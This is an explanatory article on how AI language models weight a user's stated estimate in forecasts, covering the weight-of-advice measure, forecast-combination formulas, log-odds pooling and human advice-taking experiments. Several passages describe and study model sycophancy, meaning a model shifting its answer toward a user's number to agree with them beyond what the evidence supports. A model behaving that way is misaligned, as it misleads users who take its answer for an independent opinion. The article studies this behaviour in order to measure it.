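# How AI models weight a user's estimate in forecasting and judgment

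## What it means for a model to weight a user's estimate

When people consult an AI language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, they often include their own estimate, which may be a deadline, a diagnosis or a probability. Suppose a user wants to know whether a bill will become law this year and writes, "I think about 40%, what do you think?" The model answers 45%, but it would have answered 70% if the user had left out the 40%.

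The user can't see that. To them, the model's 45% looks like a second opinion close to their own, and they will probably become more confident in a forecast the model would otherwise have disputed. Researchers study how far models move toward a user's number, how far they should move, and whether the resulting answer still reflects an independent opinion.

People included their own estimates when asking each other for advice before chatbots existed. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) reports five preregistered studies of this habit, with 6,981 participants. Someone who needs a time estimate, for example, can ask an open question or can add "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" People who wanted to look capable added their own number more often. This did make a better impression, but their final decisions were less accurate.

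### The model as judge, the user as advisor

In 1995, Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system, a design for studying advice, in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that earlier research studied either groups of equals who decide together or individuals who decide alone, and taking advice fits neither case. In the new design, one person, the judge, makes an estimate without help. The judge then sees an estimate from someone else, the advisor, and gives a final estimate, which is the only one that counts. The pair usually works through a series of questions. In many experiments, the advice is just a number that a computer generated or an earlier participant gave. This removes most of the social interaction, so researchers can see the effect of the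 advice itself.

In the exchange about the bill, the model is the judge and the user is the advisor. The model's 70% is its blind estimate, the user's 40% is the advice, and 45% is the revised estimate. The model counts as the judge because it has to produce an estimate after seeing someone else's, even though the user thinks of it as the advisor and will make the eventual decision.

A model's situation differs from that of a judge in a laboratory experiment in two ways. The judge commits to a blind estimate before any advice arrives, whereas the model reads the user's estimate of 40% before it has estimated anything. A researcher therefore has to get the model's blind estimate from a separate conversation, with the user's number deleted. In one respect this is cleaner than working with people, who cannot forget their first answer. The user also reads the model's reply and can object to it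 at once. Most laboratory advisors cannot react to what judges do with their advice, and in 2017 Treffenstädt knew of no earlier experiment in which they could.

### Measuring the move

The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the blind estimate to the advice that the revised estimate covers:

weight of advice = (revised − blind) / (advice − blind)

For the bill, this gives (45 − 70) / (40 − 70) = 25/30, or 0.83. A model that ignored the user would score 0, and one that adopted the user's number would score 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, point out that the formula treats the revised estimate as a weighted average of the other two. Here the user's number gets five sixths of the weight and the model's original estimate gets one sixth.

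Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, warn that ratios of this kind bring "several measurement problems". The most obvious is that the formula divides by zero when the user's number equals the blind estimate. When the two are close, small chance variations in the estimates cause large changes in the weight.

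A model can answer the same question differently on each run, so a weight calculated from a single blind run is often unreliable when the user's estimate is close to the model's. Suppose the blind answers average 70%, the user says 66%, and the revised answers average 67%, for a weight of 0.75. If a researcher uses a single blind run instead of the average, a run of 67% gives a weight of 0 and a run of 65% gives a weight of 2. A run of 66% leaves the weight undefined because it equals the user's estimate. The weight varies much less when the user's estimate is further away. If the user says 40% and the revised answers average 45%, single blind runs of 65% and 75% give weights of 0.80 and 0.86.

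The blind and revised estimates each have to be an average over many runs. If single answers typically differ from their long-run mean by 5 points, an average of 25 runs typically differs from it by 1 point, and an average of five by a little over 2. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) drew five answers per question in one version of their tests. They also tried a shortcut, asking the model how many times out of ten it would predict the outcome. On average, the resulting probabilities were considerably less consistent with one another than those from asking directly.

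Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 also cause problems. If a model's initial estimate is 70% and the user's is 40%, a final answer of 35% goes past the user's estimate and gives a weight of 1.17, while a final answer of 75% moves away from it and gives a weight of −0.17. Researchers often truncate such values to 1 and 0, which can make a model seem influenced by users when it isn't. For example, if noise alone gives a model that ignores users a weight of −0.2 on one question and 0.2 on the next, the true average is 0, but truncation raises it to 0.1.

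*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares two ways of handling rounds in which the advice is close to the initial estimate, using an experiment with human participants. The first drops every round in which the advice was less than five units from the initial estimate, truncates the remaining ratios and averages them. The second fits a single weight to all rounds, choosing the one that best predicts the movements from the distances. Each round then counts in proportion to the square of its distance, so rounds with very small distances have little effect. Suppose that, in addition to the question about the bill, there was a second question on which the model moved 5 points toward advice only 2 points away. The weights for the two questions are 0.83 and 2.5. Their plain average is an absurd 1.67, while the pooled weight is 0.84.

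Pooling produces a weight that mostly describes how the judge treats distant advice, which is a problem when the weight varies with distance, as it does among people. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to both very near and very far advice. Near advice often got a weight of exactly zero but still made people more confident in their initial answer, so a zero weight does not prove that the judge made no use of the advice. Averages can also mislead because they can hide different responses to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice taking as a choice between declining the advice, adopting it whole and compromising. A judge who declines and adopts advice equally often will have an average weight of 0.5 without ever compromising.

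When the estimates are probabilities, the weight also depends on the scale used to measure them. Going from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong by four fifths, while going from 50% to 55% is a larger step in percentage points but cuts it by only a tenth. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) therefore uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. For the bill, this barely changes the weight (0.84 instead of 0.83). For a model that goes from 99% to 95% after a user says 90%, the weight is 0.44 in percentage points and 0.69 in log-odds. The paper's method also doesn't require a blind estimate. It uses up to 32 prompts about the same claim, in which the user sounds anywhere from sceptical to convinced, and measures how steeply the support in the model's answers rises with the support in the prompts. If the model takes a weighted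 average, that slope is the weight.

### Evidence, anchoring and agreement

None of these measures shows why the model moved, and there are at least three possible reasons.

The user's estimate may be evidence. Someone who has followed a bill through committee knows things that the model may not, and their estimate of "about 40%" is a crude summary of that knowledge, so it is sensible to take it into account.

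A user's estimate may act as an anchor, a number that pulls a later estimate toward itself even when it carries no information. Or the model may move toward the user's estimate because it has learned to agree with users. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that affirm what they already think, so a model can learn to side with whoever is asking. Agreement that goes beyond what the evidence in the user's view warrants is usually called sycophancy. Diagnosing it therefore requires knowing how far the evidence justified moving, as well as how far the model moved.

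Three models could each give an estimate of 70% before seeing the user's estimate of 40%, and 45% afterward. The first treats the user as much better informed than itself. The second would have moved to 45% even if the 40 had come from an irrelevant source. The third would have given 70% to anyone except this user. All three have a weight of 0.83 and give the user the same reply, so a researcher can tell them apart only by changing the conditions and checking whether the 45% changes.

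A test can vary whether the number it presents is informative. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) retells the classic demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman (1974). They spun a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25, and people who saw 65 guessed 45, so a 55-point difference on the wheel produced a 20-point difference in the estimates. Everyone could see that the wheel's number had nothing to do with Africa. Collins contrasts this with asking whether Elvis died before or after the age of 75, where a listener may reasonably suspect that the questioner picked 75 for a reason.

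Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, compared the two cases by presenting the same number as advice to some people and as an arbitrary anchor to others. The anchor got less weight, but it still moved the judgments. The same comparison on the model might show that a meaningless 40 shifts its estimate from 70% to 64%, which would be a weight of 0.2. Anchoring could then account for about a quarter of the 0.83, and the rest would need another explanation.

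Experiments can also vary the source of an estimate. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) argues for keeping the content of advice fixed and varying only how it is framed. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 human participants, found that people moved 32% of the way toward an advisor's estimate when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. Even 48% may be too low, since people tend to give advice less weight than its accuracy deserves (egocentric discounting). Anchoring should have the same effect whoever supplies the estimate, so the difference between 32% and 48% suggests that people treat advice as evidence. It is less clear whether the 32% itself reflects evidence or anchoring.

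For models, the useful comparison is between how they respond to a user's opinion and how they respond to the same opinion from someone else. Atwell and colleagues asked models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named third party's opinion, then with the same opinion presented as the user's. Compared with no opinion, the user's opinion moved GPT-4o mini by 0.56 in log-odds and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by 0.45. (Starting from 50%, those are moves to about 64% and 61%.) But GPT-4o mini moved almost as far, 0.48, when the opinion was the third party's. Llama moved slightly the other way for the third party, so its whole shift depended on the opinion being the user's.

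That last part is an imperfect measure of sycophancy, because users may know more than a stranger with a first name does, especially about their own affairs, and mentioning the stranger's view may hint at the user's. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, try to test more directly whether models are pleasing the user. They leave the user's false claim in place and vary whether the answer goes to the user or to a private grader whose verdict the user never learns. If the model were humouring the user, its answers to the grader should depend less on the claim. Across four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the claim shifted answers by about the same amount either way.

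This is evidence against the idea that models withhold a more accurate answer when the user will see it. It is weaker evidence about where the deference came from. A model that learned to agree with users during training may still agree when no user is present. Both conditions also included an instruction that only factual correctness would affect the model's score, which could have reduced any tendency to please the user.

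The remaining comparison uses advice of known accuracy. Suppose the model's blind estimate is 70% that the bill passes, and a source that has been right on 80% of such yes-or-no questions says it will fail. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of 70 to 30 by 20 to 80, which gives 37% if the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model that drops to 15% has overreacted, whatever the reason. If the source has been right only half the time, its advice provides no evidence and the model should not move at all. Using this kind of comparison, Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...*, found that opposing advice moved a model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. Outside the laboratory, a user who says "I think about 40%" does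 not supply the track record this calculation needs.

### Why following advice is not in itself anchoring bias

People's answers can also land near an estimate an AI has just shown them, and Collins objects to readily calling this anchoring bias. In 2022, Rastogi and colleagues published experiments in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction to help them. The experimenters told workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples to match. Its real accuracy on the test data was about 66%, and in the first experiment the experimenters deliberately flipped eight of its predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. In the second experiment, workers with AI help did worse than unaided workers on the cases the AI got wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues attributed to anchoring bias.

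Collins replies that the workers could have avoided the loss only by ignoring the AI, and that the experimenters had given them excellent reasons to trust it. On the cases the AI got right, workers with its help did much better than those without. Whatever made workers less likely to follow a wrong prediction also made them less likely to follow a right one. On this view, to show bias, one has to establish what a reasonable person would have done with the information supplied and show that the workers did something else. Shapira and colleagues similarly judge a model's revision by the support available when the model made it, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and an unsupported guess is sometimes right.

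The argument is sound, but the workers may still have been partly at fault, because a person can treat a recommendation as information and still adjust too little from it. Collins notes that the experiment recorded only whether workers disagreed with the AI, so it could not distinguish those who adjusted too little from those who deferred until they saw a clear reason not to.

The model that moved from 70% to 45% was right to move some way toward the user's 40%, because that estimate was not a random number. If the bill passes, that will not prove that the model should have stayed at 70%. The model gave the user's estimate a weight of 0.83. That might be about right if the user is a legislative aide who has counted the votes, but it is far too high if the user only glanced at a headline, especially if the model had already used the same news.

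## How much weight a user's estimate deserves

Suppose a user asks how long a building permit will take and adds that they expect 90 days. The model's blind estimate is 60 days. A good revised estimate might be 60, 66 or 75, depending on how large each party's errors usually are and whether they tend to err in the same direction. Economists worked out how to combine two forecasts of the same quantity in the 1960s, and their solution also works for a model and a user.

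### The best weight

The model's typical error is σm and the user's is σu, each measured as the square root of the mean squared error over many questions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in step. We assume for now that the model and the user are both unbiased, meaning that each one's overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the long run.

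If the model gives the user a weight of w, its revised estimate is (1 − w) times its blind estimate plus w times the user's. Its error is the same mixture of the two errors. Squaring the mixture and averaging over many questions gives

mean squared error = (1 − w)²σm² + w²σu² + 2w(1 − w)ρσuσm

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, plot this error against the weight and get a parabola with one lowest point. The slope there is zero:

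−2(1 − w)σm² + 2wσu² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσuσm = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight, which Bates and Granger published in 1969:

w* = (σm² − ρσuσm) / (σu² + σm² − 2ρσuσm)

Suppose the model is typically off by 10 days and the user by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight for the user's estimate is then 10²/(10² + 20²), or 0.2. If the model estimates 60 days and the user estimates 90, the model should move to 66. Its typical error falls from 10 days to 8.9. So a user whose errors are twice as large as the model's can still improve the answer a little, because unrelated errors sometimes cancel.

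If the correlation is 0.5, the numerator becomes 100 − 100 and the best weight is 0. The same correlation would arise if a user knew the model's estimate and added random noise with a mean square of 300, which would contribute no useful information. The user's mean squared error would be 100 + 300 = 400, for a typical error of 20 days, and its correlation with the model's error would be exactly 0.5.

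At higher correlations the best weight on the user's estimate is negative. With a correlation of 0.8 it is −1/3, and the model should respond to the user's 90 days by lowering its own estimate from 60 to 50. The user is making the same mistake as the model in an exaggerated form, so a high number from the user suggests that the model's is too high as well. Claeskens and colleagues show that both weights stay between 0 and 1 only while the correlation is below the smaller typical error divided by the larger, here 10/20, or 0.5. Moving away from the user's estimate is risky, however, because it requires knowing the correlation well. If the correlation were really 0.5, going down to 50 would raise the typical error to 11.5 days.

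Two equally accurate parties should always get half the weight each, but averaging their estimates helps less the more their errors are correlated. If both are typically off by 10 days, averaging cuts that to 7.1 days when their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 9.5 days when the correlation is 0.8.

### What bias changes

Some users' estimates are consistently too high or too low. Suppose this user's estimates are 15 days too low on average, in addition to the 20 days of random error. If this bias is known, the model should add 15 days to the user's estimate before weighting it. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Bates and Granger also recommended checking each set of forecasts for bias and correcting it before choosing the weights.

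If the model doesn't know about the bias, the bias counts as extra error. The user's mean squared error becomes 400 + 225 = 625, and the best weight for the user's estimate drops from 0.2 to 0.14.

A bias that both parties share is worse, since no weighting can remove it. If the permit office has lost half its staff and neither party has heard, both estimates might be 15 days too low. The best weight is still 0.2, but the typical error only falls from 18.0 days to 17.5. Averaging helps more when the biases are opposite. If the model runs 10 days high and the user 10 days low, the best weight rises to 1/3, and the typical error falls from 14.1 days to 10.

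### Getting the weight wrong

A model can rarely determine the best weight, w*, exactly, but any weight between 0 and 2w* gives a lower error than ignoring the user. This is because the error is a parabola in the weight, symmetric around w*, so it is the same at 2w* as at 0, where the model uses only its own estimate.

If the model's typical error is 10 days, the user's is 20, and the two errors are unrelated, giving the user's estimate a weight between 0 and 0.4 improves the forecast. A weight of 0.3 gives a typical error of 9.2 days, which is close to the lowest possible. A weight of 0.5 gives 11.2 days, which is worse than ignoring the user's estimate. The weight of 0.83 from the example about the bill would give 16.7 days. A weight of 0.83 helps only if the user's typical error is at most 1.18 times the model's, and it is the best weight only if the user's error is less than half the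 model's.

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, analyse a judge who misjudges how good the advisor is. They assume unbiased, unrelated errors, so the best weight depends only on the advisor's mean squared error divided by the judge's own. For the permit, that ratio is 400/100 = 4, and the best weight on the user's estimate is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A model that put the ratio at a third of its true value would use a weight of 0.43, and its typical error would be 10.3 days, slightly worse than if it ignored the user. A model that put the ratio at three times its true value would use a weight of 0.08, and its typical error would be 9.4 days, still better than if it ignored the user. Underrating the user therefore does less harm than overrating them when the model is the better estimator, and more harm when the user is.

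Bednarik and Schultze compare this imperfect weighting with two simpler policies. One is to average the two estimates whatever their quality. Averaging does better when the parties are close in accuracy and the judge misjudges the difference, but weighting tolerates a fair amount of misjudgment. If a judge's typical error is 50% larger than the advisor's, weighting still beats averaging when the judge misjudges the ratio of their errors by 50% in either direction. For the permit, weighting beats averaging as long as the model correctly identifies itself as the more accurate of the two.

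The other policy is to pick the better party and use that estimate alone. This beats weighting only when one party is much better and the judge can tell which one but badly underestimates the gap. Suppose the user works at the permit office and is typically off by 2 days, but the model rates the user as only slightly more accurate than itself and gives their estimate a weight of 0.56. The combined estimate is then typically off by 4.6 days, compared with 2 for the user's estimate alone. More often the gap is small, and picking is risky because a judge who picks the wrong party loses everything the other one knew.

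This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that the model's errors and the user's are unrelated, and knowing how accurate the user is doesn't protect a model when that assumption is wrong. A model might know both accuracies perfectly but wrongly assume that the errors are unrelated, and so give the user's estimate a weight of 0.2. If the correlation is in fact 0.5, using the user's estimate raises the model's typical error from 10 days to 10.6.

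### Distant estimates and wild guesses

So far the weight has been the same whether the user said 65 days or 165. That is right if the user's errors follow a single bell curve, but users are a mixture of people who have looked into the matter and people who type the first number that comes to mind.

Suppose nine users in ten are as accurate as the model, with a typical error of 10 days, and the tenth is guessing, with a typical error of 50 days. All errors are independent and follow bell curves. An informed user's estimate deserves a weight of 0.5 and a guesser's about 0.04. The model isn't told which kind of user it has, but it can use the gap between the two estimates as evidence. An informed user's estimate typically differs from the model's by 14 days, so a gap of 50 days would be very unusual for an informed user but ordinary for a guesser. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the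 user is guessing, given the gap, and that probability determines the best weight.

| Distance from the blind estimate | Probability that the user is guessing | Best weight | Resulting move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4% | 0.48 | 4.8 days |
| 20 days | 7% | 0.47 | 9.3 days |
| 30 days | 20% | 0.41 | 12.3 days |
| 40 days | 55% | 0.24 | 9.8 days |
| 50 days | 91% | 0.08 | 4.0 days |

Past a certain point, the model should move less as the user's number gets more extreme, both in absolute terms and as a proportion of the gap between their estimates. People don't seem to do this. In the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, the absolute size of people's adjustments kept growing as the advice got further from their own estimates. People also gave low weight to advice very near their own estimates, which the calculation doesn't support.

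*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of mathematics on this kind of conflict. If errors follow a bell curve, combining two sources that disagree widely produces a compromise that may be implausible according to both. If extreme errors are more common than a bell curve allows, the result usually moves towards one source, and the other loses some or all of its influence as the conflict grows.

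It rejects whichever source is more likely to be wildly wrong, which isn't always the user. If users were reliable and the model blundered on one question in ten, the weights in the table would be swapped, and at 50 days the user's estimate would deserve a weight of 0.92. A model whose information is a year old can be badly wrong about a permit office that closed last week. A large gap is therefore reason to suspect that either the user or the model has made a serious mistake or knows something important, and the model has to work out which of them it is before it can use the gap to set a weight.

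### Why simple averaging is hard to beat

A formula for the best weight has been available since 1969, but forecasters who use it mostly haven't done better than those who just take the average. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the performance of the "optimal" weights as poor in practice. A study quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* found "only a very modest case" for anything other than equal weights.

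The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the error sizes and correlations from past errors, so the weight they calculate can be further from the true optimum than 0.5 is. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the mistakes in the weight are unrelated to the forecasts, they increase the mean squared error by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts.

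Suppose the model is typically off by 10 days and the user by 12, with unrelated errors. The best weight for the user's estimate is 0.41, which gives a typical error of 7.7 days, compared with 7.8 for a simple average. The gain is so small that an estimated weight that is typically off by 0.1 does worse than averaging. To estimate the weight more accurately than that, the model would need roughly 30 past questions on which it could score both itself and this user, and hardly any conversation supplies that many.

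Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, adds that estimation errors can cancel the gain from better weights only if that gain was small to begin with. The gain is often small among economic forecasts, because forecasters tend to use similar data and methods, but it need not be small when a language model combines its estimate with that of an arbitrary user. If the user's errors are unrelated to the model's, averaging helps only when the user's typical error is less than 1.73 times the model's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.30. Bednarik and Schultze add that a judge with one advisor has only one ratio to estimate, whereas someone combining twenty forecasts has to estimate many weights, and the errors accumulate. Averaging is therefore a sensible default for a user who seems about as well informed as the model, but a poor one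 for users in general.

Correlations are especially hard to estimate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, reports that methods that ignored correlations did better than methods that tried to allow for them. The latter did worse because they calculated correlations from short records of past errors. A model can still allow for ρ when it has other evidence that its estimate and the user's overlap, such as the user quoting an article the model has already read.

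### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Because it is a mean squared error, the formula for the best weight applies to probabilities too. However, the formula is for averaging the probabilities themselves, and many forecasters prefer to average log-odds.

Suppose the model gives a stalled bill a 1% chance and the user gives it 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives a lower figure. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the square root of 99 times 9 is about 30, so the combined odds are about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. The two methods give nearly the same result near the middle of the scale. For the earlier bill, with 70% from the model and 40% from the user, equal weights give 55% when averaging probabilities and 55.5% when averaging log odds.

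The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for 5.5%. If one of the two parties is right and there is no way to tell which, 5.5% is the correct probability. Averaging log-odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when a question has several possible answers. Suppose three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds question by question puts each outcome at 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, even though one of them must happen. A single careless extreme number can also greatly distort the average of the log-odds. If the model says 10% and the user types "one in a million", the average of the probabilities is still 5%, but the average of the log-odds is about 1 in 3,000.

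Supporters of log-odds see that last property as an advantage, because people who give extreme probabilities often have a reason. A reader of the essay simulated forecasters who check the same developing news at different times. Those who checked later knew more and tended to be closer to 0% or 100%. Averaging log-odds gives extreme numbers more influence, so it did better. The same reader adds that averaging log-odds consistently beats averaging probabilities on single yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

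There is also a theoretical argument for averaging log-odds, which Dietrich and List discuss in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014). When everyone receives the same news, averaging log-odds gives the same result whether the parties update on the news before or after pooling their probabilities. Averaging the probabilities themselves lacks this property, and Dietrich and List conclude that it can be justified as fair but not as a way to track the evidence. That seems too strong, because averaging probabilities could track the evidence when one party is right and nobody knows which.

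How much weight a model should give a stranger's extreme estimate depends on whether the number is more likely to reflect knowledge or carelessness. If a user puts the chance of an event at one in a million after reading the official cancellation, that estimate should count for a lot. If the user gives no explanation, averaging the user's probability with the model's is safer because it limits the error a bad estimate can cause.

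### When both parties used the same source

Both kinds of average always fall within the range of the two estimates, but the right answer is sometimes outside it. Suppose a bill starts with a 50% chance of passing, and the model and the user each find separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1/3, so together they multiply the odds by 1/9. That lowers the bill's chance to 10%, but both averages give 25%.

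The right answer also depends on the starting probability. If the bill had started at 10% and each party's evidence had raised it to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Dietrich and List make the same point with a panel of climate experts who each say 90% based on private evidence. The panel's combined estimate should be higher than 90%. They propose multiplying the odds, as Bayes' rule does for an advisor's plain yes or no.

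Now suppose the model and the user both got their 25% from the same newspaper story. The right answer is 25% because there is only one piece of evidence, and a model that multiplied the odds would count the story twice and reach 10%. The model can't choose between 25% and 10% without knowing where the two estimates came from.

Most conversations fall somewhere between these cases. In the permit example, suppose there are three equally reliable sources with unrelated errors. The model and the user have both read a local article that points to 40 days. Only the model has seen records from a nearby town, which point to 64, and only the user knows about a neighbour's experience, which also points to 64. Each averages their two sources and estimates 52 days. Any weighted average of the two estimates is also 52, but the average of the three sources is 56, because combining the estimates counts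 the article twice and each of the other sources once.

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll ask each person for a best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. Someone who says "52, but most people would say 45" probably has private information that points to a higher number. Their method uses such gaps to separate what people share from what only they know, then recombines the two.

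If the user has read only the article, their best estimate is 40. The model has used the article and the town records, so it already has everything the user has. In the formula, the correlation between their errors is 0.71, equal to the ratio of the model's typical error to the user's, so the best weight on the user's estimate is 0. The best weight is 0 whenever the model has already made the best use of all the information behind the user's number. This is probably common for a model that can search the web, at least on public questions such as whether a bill will pass. On private matters, such as how far along the user's paperwork is, the user nearly always knows something the model doesn't.

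### What a model can learn about the user

To decide how much weight a user's estimate deserves, a model would need information about its own and the user's typical error on that kind of question, any biases, how likely each is to be wildly wrong, and how much of their information overlaps. Its own error patterns could in principle be measured from its scored answers to past questions. Sampling its answer to the same question many times isn't enough, because the answers can agree with each other and still be wrong.

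Often a user writes only "I think about 40%", and the best the model can do is treat them as a typical user who would say that. That can mean giving the estimate little weight, even if many users are as accurate as the model. Suppose the model has a typical error of 10 days, half of all users do too, and the other half have one of 30, with all errors unrelated. The formula uses the average of the users' squared errors, which is 500, so the best single weight for a user's estimate is 100/600, or 0.17. The weight is this low because squaring magnifies the poor estimators' large errors. Using 0.17 for everyone would give the model a typical error of 9.1 days. If it could tell the two groups apart and gave them 0.5 and 0.1, the error would be 8.4 days. Averaging its estimate equally with every user's would give 12.2 days, which is worse than the 10 days it would get by ignoring users.

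Conversations contain clues about how much a user knows. A user may mention a job, a document or a phone call that morning, and it is usually obvious whether the question concerns their own affairs. Their reasons are the most useful thing they can add. If a user says "I think 40%, because two members of the committee told me they're switching sides," the model can judge that evidence directly, and it should revise its estimate a lot if it was relying on last month's vote count. It should then give the 40% itself less additional weight, because its estimate already reflects most of the information behind that number. Claims of expertise are weaker evidence, because anyone can type them.

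The model can also ask what the user's estimate is based on, to learn how much their information overlaps with its own. If the user can't explain their number, Palley and Soll's question about what most people would say could help. If the user can't answer either question, a model at 70% might reasonably give the user's 40% a weight of 0.2 and say 64%, provided it has some reason to think the user isn't just repeating the news. It would help to also give the 70% it reached without the user's estimate, since the user may average the reply with their own 40% and count that number twice.

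## How people weight advice in the laboratory

Since the 1990s, psychologists have shown people someone else's estimate and measured how far they move their own toward it. People usually move too little. Participants often earn a bonus for accuracy but nothing for agreeing, so these experiments are a useful comparison for a model that has been given a user's estimate.

### How far people move

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people low, medium or high levels of training in judging the severity of disease outbreaks from several cues. In the test session, participants received advice but no longer got feedback on their accuracy. They moved their judgments about 20 to 30% of the way toward the advice. They moved further when the advisor had more experience than they did, and the shift grew with the difference in experience. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices,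 apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked students when historical events happened, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls. The students then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own, with a small bonus for each final answer that beat the average. They gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both. They also formed opinions of their advisors quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

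*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) used the same kind of quiz. Thirty students dated 15 events, and a computer picked each piece of advice at random from 50 earlier students' answers. The advisors were about as accurate as the students they advised, with average errors of 50 and 56 years respectively, so a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5.

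The advice still reduced the students' average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each question. These weights averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 higher than the students' average weight. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut the remaining error by only 3 to 6%, because error changes little near the best weight. For example, if two parties are each typically off by 10 days and their errors are unrelated, a steady weight of 0.27 lowers the typical error to 7.8 days, and the best weight of 0.5 lowers it to 7.1.

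Across the 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, the average weight is 0.39. For most of the quizzes used, researchers can only work out the best weight afterward. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, built a task that lets researchers set the best weight beforehand. If the judge and the advisor each get the same number of independent, unbiased measurements of an unknown quantity, the best weight is exactly 0.5. Participants in both Germany and China still gave advice too little weight.

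### What the average hides

Yaniv's average weight of 0.27 covers a wide range of responses. In 58% of the 450 revisions, students stayed close to their own answer, giving the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less. In 20% the weight was near 0.5, and in 22% students moved most of the way to the advisor's answer, with a weight of about 0.7 or more.

Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, describe two basic strategies for a judge who receives an adviser's estimate. The judge can choose between that estimate and their own, or average the two. Which works better depends on how likely the judge is to pick the better estimate, how much the judge and adviser differ in accuracy, and how much their information overlaps. People often choose one estimate when averaging would work better.

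Choosing between two estimates takes more skill than it seems to, and few people know their own errors well enough to do better by choosing than by averaging. Suppose again that both parties are typically off by 10 days, with unrelated errors that follow bell curves. Averaging gives a typical error of 7.1 days. A judge who always picked the closer estimate would get 6.0, and one who picked at random would get 10. To beat averaging, the judge would have to pick the closer estimate on more than 89% of questions, assuming that the chance of picking correctly doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are.

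Two judges who put the same average weight on advice can get very different results. A judge who moves 27% of the way toward the advice on every question has a typical error of 7.8 days. A judge who adopts the advice on a random 27% of questions and ignores it on the rest gains no accuracy, because each final answer is either the judge's own estimate or the adviser's, with no averaging of the two.

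In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues sorted more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies by whether people declined advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But results differed a lot between studies, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

### Why people favour their own estimates

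Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the advisor's. If that is right, people who know more will discount advice more, because they can recall more support for their own answers. The more accurate half of the students gave advice an average weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since more accurate judges ought to give advice less weight anyway.

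In another of Yaniv's studies, a computer generated advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's estimate or subtracting it, so half the advice pointed toward the truth and half pointed away. Students gave more weight to the advice that pointed toward the truth. Among the more knowledgeable students, for example, advice about 43 years from their own estimate got a weight of 0.33 if it pointed toward the truth and 0.23 if it pointed away. They didn't know the right date, but they presumably remembered something that made the helpful advice seem more plausible.

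A second explanation is that people think they are better judges than others. Yaniv doubts that this is enough, because self-flattery alone wouldn't make people adjust to their own ignorance or to the quality of the advice. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) compares people who revised their own estimates with people who combined the estimates of others. Both groups had the same feedback on the accuracy of past judgments. People tended to average when they combined others' estimates, but they often ignored advice when one estimate was their own. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither access to reasons nor egocentric beliefs adequately explained the difference.

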